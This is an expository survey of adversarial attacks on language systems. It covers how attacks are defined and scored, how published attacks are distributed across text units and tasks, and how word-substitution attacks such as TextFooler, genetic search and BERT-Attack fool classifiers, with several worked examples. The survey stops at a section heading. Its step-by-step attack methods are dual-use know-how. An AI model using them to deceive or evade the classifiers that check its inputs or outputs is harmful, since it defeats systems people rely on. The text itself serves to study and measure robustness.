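# Adversarial attacks on language tasks: which units of text and which tasks are attacked, and why classifiers drew more attention than text generators

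## What an attack on a language system is, and how attacks are sorted

An adversarial attack on a language system is a deliberate change to its input that makes the system fail where a competent reader would not. A typical target is a classifier that labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier, based on the language model BERT, that labels the phrase "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "Perfect" is changed to "Spotless", the classifier labels the phrase negative with 100% confidence, although any reader takes the two phrases to mean the same. The altered phrase is called an adversarial example, and the classifier is called the victim model.

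Such attacks predate the current generation of neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that researchers showed in 2004 that they could get messages past the simple linear classifiers in spam filters. The term "adversarial example" came later, from work on image classifiers. The taxonomy classifies these attacks as "evasion", in which the attacker alters the input to a finished model. Poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model or its data during training, is a separate subject.

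Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, observed that most attacks edit characters or words and target classification or reading comprehension. They found that attacks on text generation mostly targeted machine translation, and that hardly any attacks targeted low-level tasks such as tagging. Testing these observations requires some agreement on what counts as an attack, a unit of text and a task.

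### The standard definition

The usual formulation comes from image research. Let f be the model and x an input to which it gives the label l. The attacker looks for the altered input x′ that solves

minimise ‖x − x′‖ subject to f(x) = l, f(x′) = l′, l ≠ l′

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs. In words, x′ is the nearest input that gets a different label.

The formula uses distance in place of the true label. If x′ is close enough to x, the true label presumably has not changed, so the model's new label must be a mistake. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) makes this assumption explicit by requiring that an ideal classifier give both inputs the same label. The assumption is fairly safe for images, because people cannot see a tiny change in the brightness of each pixel.

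The formula is also suited only to models that output a label. A translation can change by a word and be just as good, so a different output is weak evidence that an attack succeeded. For models that output sequences, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, used another condition, ‖f(x′) − y\*‖ < Δ, where y\* is an output that the attacker has chosen and Δ is the error that the attacker will accept. They tried it only on synthetic sequences of numbers, where the distance between outputs is easy to compute, unlike the distance between two German sentences.

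### What text adds to the problem

There is no obvious way to measure the distance between two texts. One candidate is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. But a change with a smaller edit distance can alter the meaning more. In "The movie was not good", deleting "not" and a space takes four edits and reverses the meaning, while replacing "movie" with "film" takes five and leaves it essentially the same.

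Another candidate uses embeddings, the lists of numbers by which neural networks represent words. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar embeddings, so an attacker might look for synonyms among a word's neighbours. But opposites also occur in similar contexts. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) gives "east" and "west", and "fast" and "slow", as examples of pairs that lie close together. Many attacks therefore use "counter-fitted" embeddings, which researchers have adjusted to pull synonyms together and push other related words apart. Even these give each word a single position, regardless of its sense in a particular sentence.

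The other difficulty is that gradients are harder to use on text. An attacker who has an image classifier's parameters can compute how the model's error changes as each pixel gets brighter or darker, then nudge every pixel in the direction that increases the error, and the result is still an image. With text, the gradient gives a direction in which to shift a word's embedding, but the shifted embedding will almost never belong to any word.

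Papernot and colleagues got around this with a dictionary. They attacked a film review classifier that had a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each represented by 128 numbers. The attack replaces a word in the review with the dictionary word whose difference from the original best matches the signs of the gradient, then moves to another word, until the label flips. Changing about 9 words per review, out of an average of 71, flipped the labels of all 2,000 reviews in the training set. But one of the results reads "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." The method solves the gradient problem but not the distance problem, and the researchers leave grammar and meaning to future work.

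Later attacks more often use the gradient to rank swaps that the attacker already considers acceptable. If ℓ is the model's loss (its error on the correct answer), the score of a swap is

∂ℓ/∂x · (x_new − x_old)

that is, the gradient multiplied by the change in embedding. One backward pass through the model is enough to score every candidate. The score is accurate only if the loss is nearly linear around x, which Roth and colleagues doubt is true in most cases, though they add that the search usually succeeds anyway. Some attackers hedge by using the score to draw up a shortlist and then running the model on each entry.

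### The tasks under attack

The tasks differ mainly in the form of their output. The samples in this table are made up.

| Task | What the system does | Sample input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classification | Labels the attitude of a text | "The plot drags and the jokes fall flat." | Negative |
| Textual entailment | Decides whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it, or does neither | "A man is playing a guitar on stage." / "A man is making music." | Supports (entailment) |
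| Reading comprehension | Answers a question about a passage | "The bridge opened in 1932, after eight years of work." / "When did the bridge open?" | 1932 |
| Machine translation | Renders a text in another language | "The train leaves at nine." | "Der Zug fährt um neun ab." |
| Summarisation | Shortens a text and keeps its main points | "The council met on Tuesday. After three hours it voted to close the old pool and build a new one." | "Council votes to replace pool." |
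| Part-of-speech tagging | Labels each word with its grammatical class | "Dogs bark loudly" | Noun, verb, adverb |
| Spelling correction | Repairs misspelt words | "I recieved your leter." | "I received your letter." |

Sentiment analysis and entailment are classification tasks, whose output is one label from a fixed list. Translation and summarisation are text generation tasks. The systems used for them in this literature are usually sequence-to-sequence models, which take one text as input and produce another word by word. Tagging and spelling correction are low-level tasks, which concern the form of a text more than its message.

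Reading comprehension is hard to place as either classification or generation, because the answer is a piece of text but many systems only choose where in the passage it starts and ends. Belinkov and Glass group it with classification, as language understanding, whereas Roth and colleagues list a well-known attack on it among those on sequence-to-sequence models. The number of attacks counted under "generation" therefore depends on where reading comprehension is placed.

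### What the attacker edits

In the sentence "The service was quick and the food was good," a character edit might change "service" to "servcie". Most readers easily correct the slip, but a model that looks up whole words may have no entry for "servcie". Other character edits imitate keyboard slips or swap in characters that look similar, such as "d" for "cl" or an accented letter for its unaccented form.

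A word edit might produce "The service was fast and the food was good." Attackers find replacements in a thesaurus, among words with nearby embeddings, or by masking the word and having a language model fill the gap. The language model's suggestions tend to fit better because it uses the context, but this makes the attack slower.

Sentence edits either add text or paraphrase the existing text. Given "The service was quick and the food was good," an attacker can leave the sentence unchanged and add a distracting one after it, such as "The restaurant is opposite the station." The attacker can also paraphrase the original as "We ate well and did not wait long," which keeps hardly any of its words.

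### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. The NIST taxonomy defines the term more strictly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and calls intermediate cases grey-box. A black-box attacker has none of this information. Some black-box attackers send the model altered inputs and use the confidence scores it returns. Others see only the final label, which makes it harder to find an input that fools the model. Black-box attackers can also build a substitute model, attack it using gradients, and try the results on the real one, since an input that fools one model often fools another. Some never query any model and instead introduce typing errors by a fixed rule.

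An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong output. When a task has only two labels, such as "positive" and "negative", the two kinds of attack are the same because there is only one wrong output.

The two aims differ widely in translation. Roth and colleagues describe a targeted attack on an English-to-German system that correctly translated "Save me it's over 100°F". When the attackers changed 100°F to 102°F, the system produced "Rette mich, es ist über 22°C", replacing a dangerous temperature with a mild one that the attackers had chosen in advance. The edit slightly changed the source's meaning, but the correct translation was still clear.

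Untargeted attacks on such systems have no standard goal. Most try to lower the output's score on some quality measure. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* (2021) sets out a stricter criterion, under which the edit must preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the output. Researchers disagree about how well published attacks preserve the source's meaning.

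### The four parts of an attack

Sorting attacks by unit, task, knowledge and aim can make them look more different than they are, since many differ in only one component. Morris and colleagues' TextAttack, a software library of published attacks, breaks each attack into four components. A goal function tests whether the attack succeeded, and constraints limit which altered texts are admissible. A transformation generates candidate edits, and a search method determines which to try and in what order.

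A toy attack on the review "A charming little film" has all four. The probabilities are invented. The classifier gives the review a 0.94 probability of being positive. The goal is to push that below 0.50. The constraints are to leave "A" unchanged, change at most two words, and keep each word's part of speech. The transformation replaces a word with an entry from a tiny thesaurus: "delightful", "likeable" or "quaint" for "charming"; "small" or "modest" for "little"; "movie" or "picture" for "film".

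The search starts by deleting each word in turn to see how much the classifier relies on it. Without "charming" the probability falls to 0.55, without "film" to 0.88, and without "little" to 0.92, so the attack replaces "charming" first. Substituting "delightful" gives 0.96, "likeable" 0.74 and "quaint" 0.61, so the attack keeps "quaint". For "film", "picture" gives 0.52 and "movie" gives 0.44, so it chooses "movie". The classifier now labels "A quaint little movie" as negative, and the attack stops after nine queries.

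The attacker could also have tried all 23 admissible rewrites here, but a longer review would have too many. Twenty replaceable words with three synonyms each allow about a trillion versions if the attacker may change them all. The word-by-word search needs at most 81 queries for such a review, but it never reconsiders a swap. Genetic algorithms do, by keeping a population of altered texts and recombining the more successful ones, but they are slow. Morris and colleagues report that some of these searches took over four days on 1,000 long film reviews.

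Under the four-part description, the attacker no longer has to find the nearest x′, only one that meets the goal and passes every constraint, so distance becomes a limit rather than something to minimize. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) sort the constraints into four kinds and illustrate each with an altered version of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Writing "winter's day" breaks the constraint on meaning, and "Shall I compares thee" breaks the one on grammar. A version full of digits and stray symbols breaks the overlap constraint, which limits how far the characters may differ. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but breaks the fourth constraint, that the text should not make a reader suspect tampering.

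The constraints that matter depend on the attacker's purpose and the task. An edit that preserves meaning can still change the correct label. For example, if the task is to tell modern from early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the label.

Because the parts are separable, researchers can adapt an attack to another task. They can use a synonym attack on classifiers against a translation system by changing only the goal function, for instance to require that the new translation share no words with the original one.

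### Measuring success

Attack success rate is the percentage of correctly handled inputs that an attack turns into errors. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 72 of those 90. The success rate is 80%, and the accuracy after attack, which some papers report instead, is 18%.

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the text the attack changed. Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms, against BERT. The attack succeeded on every film review in a sample from IMDB and changed 7.2% of the words. On short news items, it succeeded 79.5% of the time and changed 23.5% of the words.

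Constraints matter as much. The TextFooler paper reported a higher success rate than an earlier genetic attack, but it also allowed less similar replacement words, with a minimum similarity of 0.5 instead of 0.75. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* found that the genetic search did better under equal constraints. TextAttack's documentation therefore advises against comparing published attacks without first matching their constraints.

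Translation has no simple equivalent of a flipped label, so researchers mostly rely on BLEU, a score that Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, introduced to compare a machine's translation with a human reference. In its common form it is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference, and BP is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

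Suppose the reference is "the train leaves at nine in the morning". An output with "ten" in place of "nine" matches 7 of 8 single words, 5 of 7 pairs, 3 of 6 triples and 1 of 5 sequences of four, for a BLEU score of exactly 50. The output "the train departs at 9 in the morning" is correct but scores 0 because it shares no sequence of four words with the reference. BLEU was designed for whole test sets, where such accidents partly even out. They can't even out when an attack targets a single sentence, so a fall in BLEU may reflect a harmless rewording.

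Scores from different papers are hard to compare too. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored one English-to-Finnish system at 22.04 with one reference translation and at 25.25 with two. Differences in how researchers split the reference into words and punctuation changed scores by up to 1.8 points. Attack papers also vary in whether they compare the output after an attack with a human reference or with the model's original output.

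## How many published attacks fall on each unit and task

Belinkov and Glass tabulated 22 attack papers from 2016 to 2018, recording what each attack edits and which task it targets. They summarised the table in words such as "most" and "relatively little" rather than numbers. For low-level tasks, they named one paper on morphological tagging, which labels features such as tense and case, and one on spelling correction. They gave no reason for the uneven spread of units and tasks, but they suggested that targeted attacks are rare because they typically require access to the model's parameters.

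Four other sources make a count possible. Zhang and colleagues took papers from the main conferences on language processing and AI, and added preprints chosen for their quality, novelty and citations. Their two tables, one of white-box attacks and one of black-box attacks, list 21 different papers after excluding six on malware detectors or medical records.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, collected 47 papers on adversarial texts, 43 of them about attacks. Their table of attacks by task has only 18 entries, so it covers less than half of their collection. The TextAttack documentation describes 19 ready-made attacks, but programmers chose which attacks to implement, so the list does not include every published attack.

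The largest collection is *Must-read Papers on Textual Adversarial Attack and Defense (TAAD)*, a reading list by Qi, Yang and Zang that began at Tsinghua University. A copy that runs to early 2021 sorts 52 attack papers by unit. The original list has grown since. According to RepositoryStats, it dates from June 2019 and has 176 saved revisions, compared with 85 in the copy. SourcePulse's *TAADpapers* lists Chenghao Yang as the current maintainer and describes the same division by unit. Ecosyste.ms' *thunlp/TAADpapers issues and pull requests* shows that contributors were still proposing papers in 2024, although one reader had asked, "Why are there fewer papers after 2023?"

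### Counts by unit

Wang and colleagues do not tabulate units. The other four sources give these totals:

| Source | Characters | Words or phrases | Sentences | More than one unit | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belinkov and Glass | 5 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 22 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 21 |
| TextAttack | 4 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Qi and colleagues | 5 | 25 | 15 | 7 | 0 | 52 |

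One of the two sentence attacks in the first row is a paraphrasing method that Belinkov and Glass label "syntax". The attack listed under "other" alters an image's pixels to change its caption. The units for HotFlip and an attack by Liang and colleagues, also in that row, follow Zhang and colleagues' labels.

Word attacks are the largest group in every row, at 48% to 79% of the total. Roth and colleagues had the same impression in 2021, writing that the literature focused mostly on changing individual tokens, meaning words or characters.

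The sources disagree sharply about how many attacks target sentences, mainly because they label the same papers differently. Jia and Liang, for example, attack reading comprehension systems by adding a distracting sentence to the passage. Belinkov and Glass call this a sentence attack, as do Qi and colleagues, but Zhang and colleagues label it "word" in their table, even though they describe the added sentence. Six of the papers that Qi and colleagues classify as sentence attacks also appear in Zhang and colleagues' tables, none with a sentence label.

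The line between character and word attacks is also unclear. Belinkov and Glass list *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, by Ebrahimi and colleagues, under words, but Zhang and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both list it under characters.

Most attacks edit characters or words, whichever set of labels is used. The proportion that edit only whole sentences ranges from zero to 29%, depending on who did the labelling. Belinkov and Glass's table has two sentence attacks, but would have four under Qi and colleagues' labels.

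### Counts by task

A paper that attacks several tasks counts once under each, so the rows in a column can add up to more than the column's total. The "other or unclear" row includes only papers that fit no other row.

| Task | Belinkov and Glass | Zhang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | TextAttack | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, including entailment | 12 | 13 | 12 | 16 | 26 |
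| Reading comprehension and question answering | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Machine translation | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Summarisation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dialogue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Low-level tasks | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Other or unclear | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Total papers or attacks | 22 | 21 | 18 | 19 | 52 |

Of Wang and colleagues' 12 classification papers, ten are on classification proper and two are on entailment. TextAttack's "other" entry is an attack that its developers call general because it works on classifiers, translation systems and entity recognisers. Qi and colleagues do not label tasks, so the tasks in the last column are taken from the papers' titles or, where a title does not indicate the task, from the labels in the other sources. The tasks of ten papers remain unclear, and one more paper concerns link prediction, the task of filling gaps in a database of facts.

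Classification leads text generation in every column, by a factor of between two and eight. If each generation paper is counted once, the ratio of classification to generation is 12 to 6 for Belinkov and Glass, 13 to 5 for Zhang and colleagues, 12 to 2 for Wang and colleagues, 16 to 2 for TextAttack and 26 to 9 for Qi and colleagues.

Counting reading comprehension as generation shrinks classification's lead but doesn't reverse it. The ratios of classification to generation become 12 to 9, 13 to 10, 12 to 4, 16 to 2 and 26 to 15. Even if all ten unclear papers in Qi and colleagues' list also concerned generation, classification would still lead by 26 to 25. In Belinkov and Glass's table, it would lead by 12 to 11 if the two attacks on image captioning counted as generation too. Classification's lead is therefore well supported, but a precise ratio would be misleading.

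The counts better support Belinkov and Glass's remark about translation. Translation accounts for five of their six generation papers, four of Zhang and colleagues' five, seven of Qi and colleagues' nine, and all the generation papers in the other two sources. Summarisation appears in three columns, but each time through the same paper, *Seq2Sick* by Cheng and colleagues, which also attacks translation.

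Low-level tasks are rare in every source, though each list misses some of the work. Belinkov and Glass name two low-level papers, neither of which is among Qi and colleagues' attack papers. Qi and colleagues list two others, both from 2020: one on dependency parsing, which maps the grammatical links between words, and one on "structured prediction", a family of tasks that includes parsing and tagging. Zhang and colleagues cite a fifth paper, on part-of-speech tagging, in a separate table of applications.

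The counts for each task also depend on how borderline tasks are classified. An attack by Sato and colleagues covers grammatical error detection as well as sentiment. Zhang and colleagues treat error detection as binary classification because a word is either an error or not, but the task concerns the form of a text as much as spelling correction does.

### Which units go with which tasks

Unit and task are linked, which the separate totals for each don't show. Of the 25 papers Qi and colleagues list as word-level, 15 attack classifiers, four attack translation, one attacks a parser, and five don't have a clear task. None is clearly about reading comprehension. Of the six attacks on reading comprehension or question answering, five are in the sentence group and the sixth uses more than one unit.

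Word attacks typically target classifiers, but character attacks do not show the same pattern. Only one of Qi and colleagues' five character attacks clearly targets a classifier, while two target translation. In Belinkov and Glass's table, both attacks on low-level tasks edit characters.

Belinkov and Glass mark five of the 22 papers they list as including targeted attacks, in which the attacker tries to control what the system produces. Four of the five attack systems that write text, three for translation and one for image captioning. Fewer papers attacked text generators than classifiers, but those that did more often included targeted attacks.

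### How far the counts can be trusted

The five sources agree, but they did not sample the literature independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had. Fourteen of Zhang and colleagues' 21 papers are also in Belinkov and Glass's table, and 16 of Belinkov and Glass's 22 are among Qi and colleagues' attack papers.

A better test uses only papers that Belinkov and Glass could not have included. Qi and colleagues list 31 papers from 2019 or later that are absent from the earlier table. The task is clear for 21 of them: 13 present attacks on classifiers, four on generators, two on reading comprehension or question answering, and two on low-level tasks. Three of the four attacks on generators concern translation. The pattern that Belinkov and Glass described in the first few years of this research therefore continued for at least two more.

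Selection is also a problem. Qi and colleagues chose papers they considered essential reading, and a field's best-known papers may cluster on its most popular task more than its other papers do. TextAttack's 16 classification attacks include three versions of one genetic algorithm that swaps words for neighbours in the same kind of embedding. Another, input reduction, deletes words while keeping the model's prediction the same, so it does not produce an adversarial example in the usual sense. TextAttack is also weak evidence about sentence attacks, because its developers included none, although several had been published before its release.

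The counts also lack a baseline, because none of the five sources compares the number of attacks on a task with the amount of research on that task. If most language research in these years concerned classification, it would be unsurprising that most attacks targeted classifiers.

Belinkov and Glass also catalogued challenge sets, which are fixed collections of difficult test cases, usually built around a linguistic phenomenon such as negation or agreement. Of the 18 entries in their table, six concern entailment, six concern translation, and none concerns sentiment. Translation received as much attention in these tests as the most popular classification task, so not all work on the weaknesses of language systems neglected translation.

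The same catalogue includes a low-level task, with 32,654 examples that test whether part-of-speech taggers can tell nouns from verbs. The boundary between challenge sets and attacks is blurred, however. Qi and colleagues count a challenge set for entailment, by Glockner and colleagues, as a word-level attack. A stricter or looser definition of "attack" would change the totals.

The counts in the tables above stop at 2021, before large language models changed what researchers attacked, and more recent reviews do not necessarily update them. *Adversarial natural language processing* (Shaw, Ansari and Ekin, 2025) draws on a search of three databases for attacks and defences published between 2018 and 2024. It excludes preprints with fewer than 50 citations, describes its coverage as incomplete, and presents highlights of the attacks rather than a full count. It also uses the term "attack" loosely.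 Its example of a word-level attack changes "The product is excellent" to "The product is terrible", which reverses the meaning, so a classifier that changed its label would be correct.

### The concentration on English

None of the five sources records the language of each attack. Belinkov and Glass observed that much of the work on analysing neural language systems dealt with English, apart from translation, which always involves a second language. They were referring chiefly to challenge sets. Outside translation, 11 of the 12 entries in their table are in English only, and the twelfth covers English, Russian, Hebrew and Italian.

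The evidence for attacks is less direct but supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues list seven data sets used in attacks on sentiment classifiers, six of English reviews and one of Arabic tweets. TextAttack's code, as displayed on uithub, has 19 recipes named after published attacks and one each for Chinese, French and Spanish. Its developers also provide tutorials on attacking French and Chinese models. Zeng, Qi and colleagues built a second toolkit, OpenAttack, with 15 attacks, and present its support for multiple languages as an advantage over other toolkits.

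Attacks that swap neighbouring letters are easier to adapt to a new language than synonym attacks, because they need little more than the text itself. A synonym attack also needs a source of replacement words in that language. Many of the word attacks in TextAttack depend on English sources, such as the lexical database WordNet or counter-fitted embeddings.

That difference may explain why researchers in Arabic tried character attacks first. Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues (2024) present *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* as the first word-level study of adversarial attacks in Arabic. In English, word attacks came first, at least in Belinkov and Glass's table, where the earliest entry is Papernot and colleagues' 2016 word attack on film reviews and the first character attack is from 2017. Word attacks thus reached Arabic about eight years later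 than English, and in both languages they began with classifiers.

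## Replacing words to fool text classifiers

The most common kind of attack in the counts replaces words to fool a classifier. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that relies on the classifier's confidence scores. TextFooler became a standard baseline for later attacks of this kind.

### How TextFooler works

TextFooler first ranks the words by deleting each in turn, as the toy attack on "A charming little film" did. For a text X with the correct label Y, the importance of a word w is

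I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

where F_Y is the confidence in Y and X∖w is the text without w. If the deletion alone flips the label to some other label Z, the attack adds the rise in confidence in Z, which is F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X). It then discards very common words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar.

The attack starts with the most important word. It collects up to 50 near-synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings and drops any with a different part of speech. It then puts each remaining candidate into the text, uses a neural network to turn the original and changed text into two lists of numbers, and drops the candidate if the lists differ too much.

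The attack then runs the classifier on every remaining candidate. If any flip the label, the attack picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

Morris and colleagues give a short example of a real attack in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. BERT labelled the review "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable" negative with 83.9% confidence. After TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", BERT labelled it positive with 99.8% confidence. Those two scores are real, but the intermediate numbers and candidate words used here to show the steps are made up.

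| Word deleted | Confidence in "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| hardly | 0.020 (label flips) | (0.839 − 0.020) + (0.980 − 0.161) = 1.638 |
| ho-hum | 0.610 | 0.229 |
| memorable | 0.780 | 0.059 |
| affair | 0.825 | 0.014 |
| watchable | 0.930 | −0.091 |

The attack skips the common words "a", "always" and "yet" and starts with "hardly". Suppose the neighbours of "hardly" are "barely", "scarcely", "just", "seldom" and "rare". The part-of-speech check removes "rare", and the sentence comparison removes "seldom". Confidence in the negative label is 0.86 with "barely", 0.81 with "scarcely" and 0.002 with "just". Only "just" flips the label, so the attack chooses it and stops after 12 queries: one for the original review, eight for the deletions and three for the candidates.

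The result is a doubtful adversarial example, because "just memorable" loses most of the criticism in "hardly memorable". The search favors such failures because it keeps whichever candidate flips the label, and a word that changes the meaning is more likely to do that than a true synonym.

### Results

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test examples from each of seven English data sets, five for classification and two for entailment. These are their results against BERT:

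| Data set | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (one-sentence film reviews) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News (news items by topic) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake News (real or fake articles) | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
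| SNLI (entailment) | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MultiNLI (entailment, matched genres) | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

Older kinds of network did worse. A convolutional network that scored 89.2% on IMDB got every review wrong after the attack, which changed 3.5% of the words. The attack easily made fake-news classifiers label real articles as fake, but making them label fake articles as real was much harder.

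Ranking the words first makes the attack much more effective. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on MR fell to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when they chose words by rank. The altered texts also mostly failed to fool other models. The convolutional network correctly labelled 84.1% of the IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT. An attacker who cannot query the real target would therefore have much less success.

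### Two other ways to find replacements

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) used a genetic algorithm a year before TextFooler. The algorithm starts with 60 copies of the text and changes one word in each. To change a word, it takes up to eight of its nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, uses a language model to keep the four that best fit the context, and picks the one that most raises the classifier's confidence in the wrong label.

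If no copy fools the classifier, the algorithm makes a new set by combining pairs of existing copies, favouring those that brought the classifier closer to the wrong label. Each word in a new copy comes at random from one of the pair, and the algorithm then changes one more word. It stops after 20 rounds if no copy has worked.

Against a recurrent network trained on IMDB, the attack succeeded on 97% of reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Without the breeding, the same word-changing step succeeded on 52%. In one review, the attack changed "terrible acting, terrible plot" to "horrific acting, horrific plot" and made a few similar swaps, which flipped the network's label from negative to positive. This failure is more convincing than the "just memorable" example because "horrific" is at least as negative as "terrible".

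Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, took their candidate replacements from BERT itself, which can predict the words likely to appear at each position in a text. They left the original word in place because, with "cat" hidden in "I like the cat", the rest of the sentence gives no basis for predicting "cat" over "dog". One pass through BERT gives candidates for every position, which makes the attack fast. For sentiment tasks, they used a dictionary to remove known antonyms from the candidates.

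Li and colleagues compared the three attacks on a BERT classifier for IMDB reviews, which was 90.9% accurate before the attacks:

| Attack | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 | 16 |
| TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 42 |
| Genetic | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 | 2,582 |

The table does not show which search is best, because the genetic attack's figures come from only 50 reviews and the three attacks allow different replacements. When Morris and colleagues compared searches under equal constraints, the genetic search had a small lead. With TextFooler's constraints, it succeeded on 95.0% of MR reviews, compared with 91.1% for TextFooler's own search, but it needed 3,226 queries per review instead of 77.

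### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

The researchers who devised these attacks reported that people usually saw the same sentiment in a review after its words were replaced. Jin and colleagues had two judges assess each of 100 altered MR reviews. The judges' labels for the original and altered reviews agreed 92% of the time, and the average similarity between the two versions was 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Alzantot and colleagues' study, 20 volunteers labelled 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment.

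Morris and colleagues suspected that the question about similarity was too easy, because two long texts that differ in a few words look similar even if those words reverse the meaning. The researchers highlighted the changes and asked paid online workers whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten people judged each of the 100 successful examples for every combination of attack and data set.

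TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70, both well below 4, which means "agree". In one example, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". According to an automatic grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the original text. Judges shown a mix of real and altered MR reviews could tell which were which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

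The researchers then built a stricter version of TextFooler. Using further human ratings, they raised the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9 and the minimum similarity between sentences to 0.98, and they rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. The average rating for meaning rose to about 4, and the attack mostly stopped working:

| Data set | Success rate, original TextFooler | Success rate, stricter version |
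|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in the success rate. Without it, the success rate on MR went back up to 52.9%, whereas removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%. The strict version could no longer flip the "hardly memorable" review, but it did find some clear errors. BERT labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative, but changing "film" to "films" made the label positive. Valid attacks exist, but they are much rarer than the original success rates suggest.

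Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) gave a harsher estimate in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They had people rate individual substitutions in context, and only 24% of TextFooler's scored above "somewhat agree" for preserving the meaning. They counted an attack as valid only if every substitution in it was valid. If each substitution has a 24% chance of being valid, an attack with two is valid about 6% of the time and an attack with three about 1%. Averaging over the number of words each attack actually changed, they estimated that 96% to 99% of successful examples from four attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, were invalid.

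That standard is stricter than the task requires, because a review can lose some of its meaning and still be plainly negative. In a study described below, TextFooler reversed the meaning of a phrase by changing "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies". Human raters still gave the whole review the most negative score possible, presumably because the rest of it was so hostile. The substitution fails Hauser and colleagues' test, but the classifier was still wrong to relabel the review as positive.

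Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, measured both properties in a much larger study. They showed 378 people reviews of up to 50 words, some of them altered by one of nine word attacks. People gave the correct sentiment label to 88.8% of the original reviews and 71.9% of the altered ones. The attacks differed widely:

| Attack | Correct label from people | Preservation of meaning (1 to 4) |
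|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| Genetic (faster version) | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| BAE (also uses BERT's suggestions) | 55.4% | 1.70 |

People's labels for reviews altered by TextFooler and the genetic attack were not significantly less accurate than their labels for unaltered reviews. Most of these altered reviews are therefore real mistakes by the classifier, even though they preserve the original meaning poorly. For BAE, people's labels were not much more accurate than chance, so many of its "successes" are probably reviews whose sentiment changed. A high success rate is weak evidence of a good attack unless people have also checked the labels.

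Small changes in meaning matter more for entailment, where they can change the right answer. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a premise about a kid running entails "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running." Li and colleagues found that people's accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 90% on original pairs to 70% on altered ones, while on IMDB it fell only from 91% to 85%.

### Can people do better?

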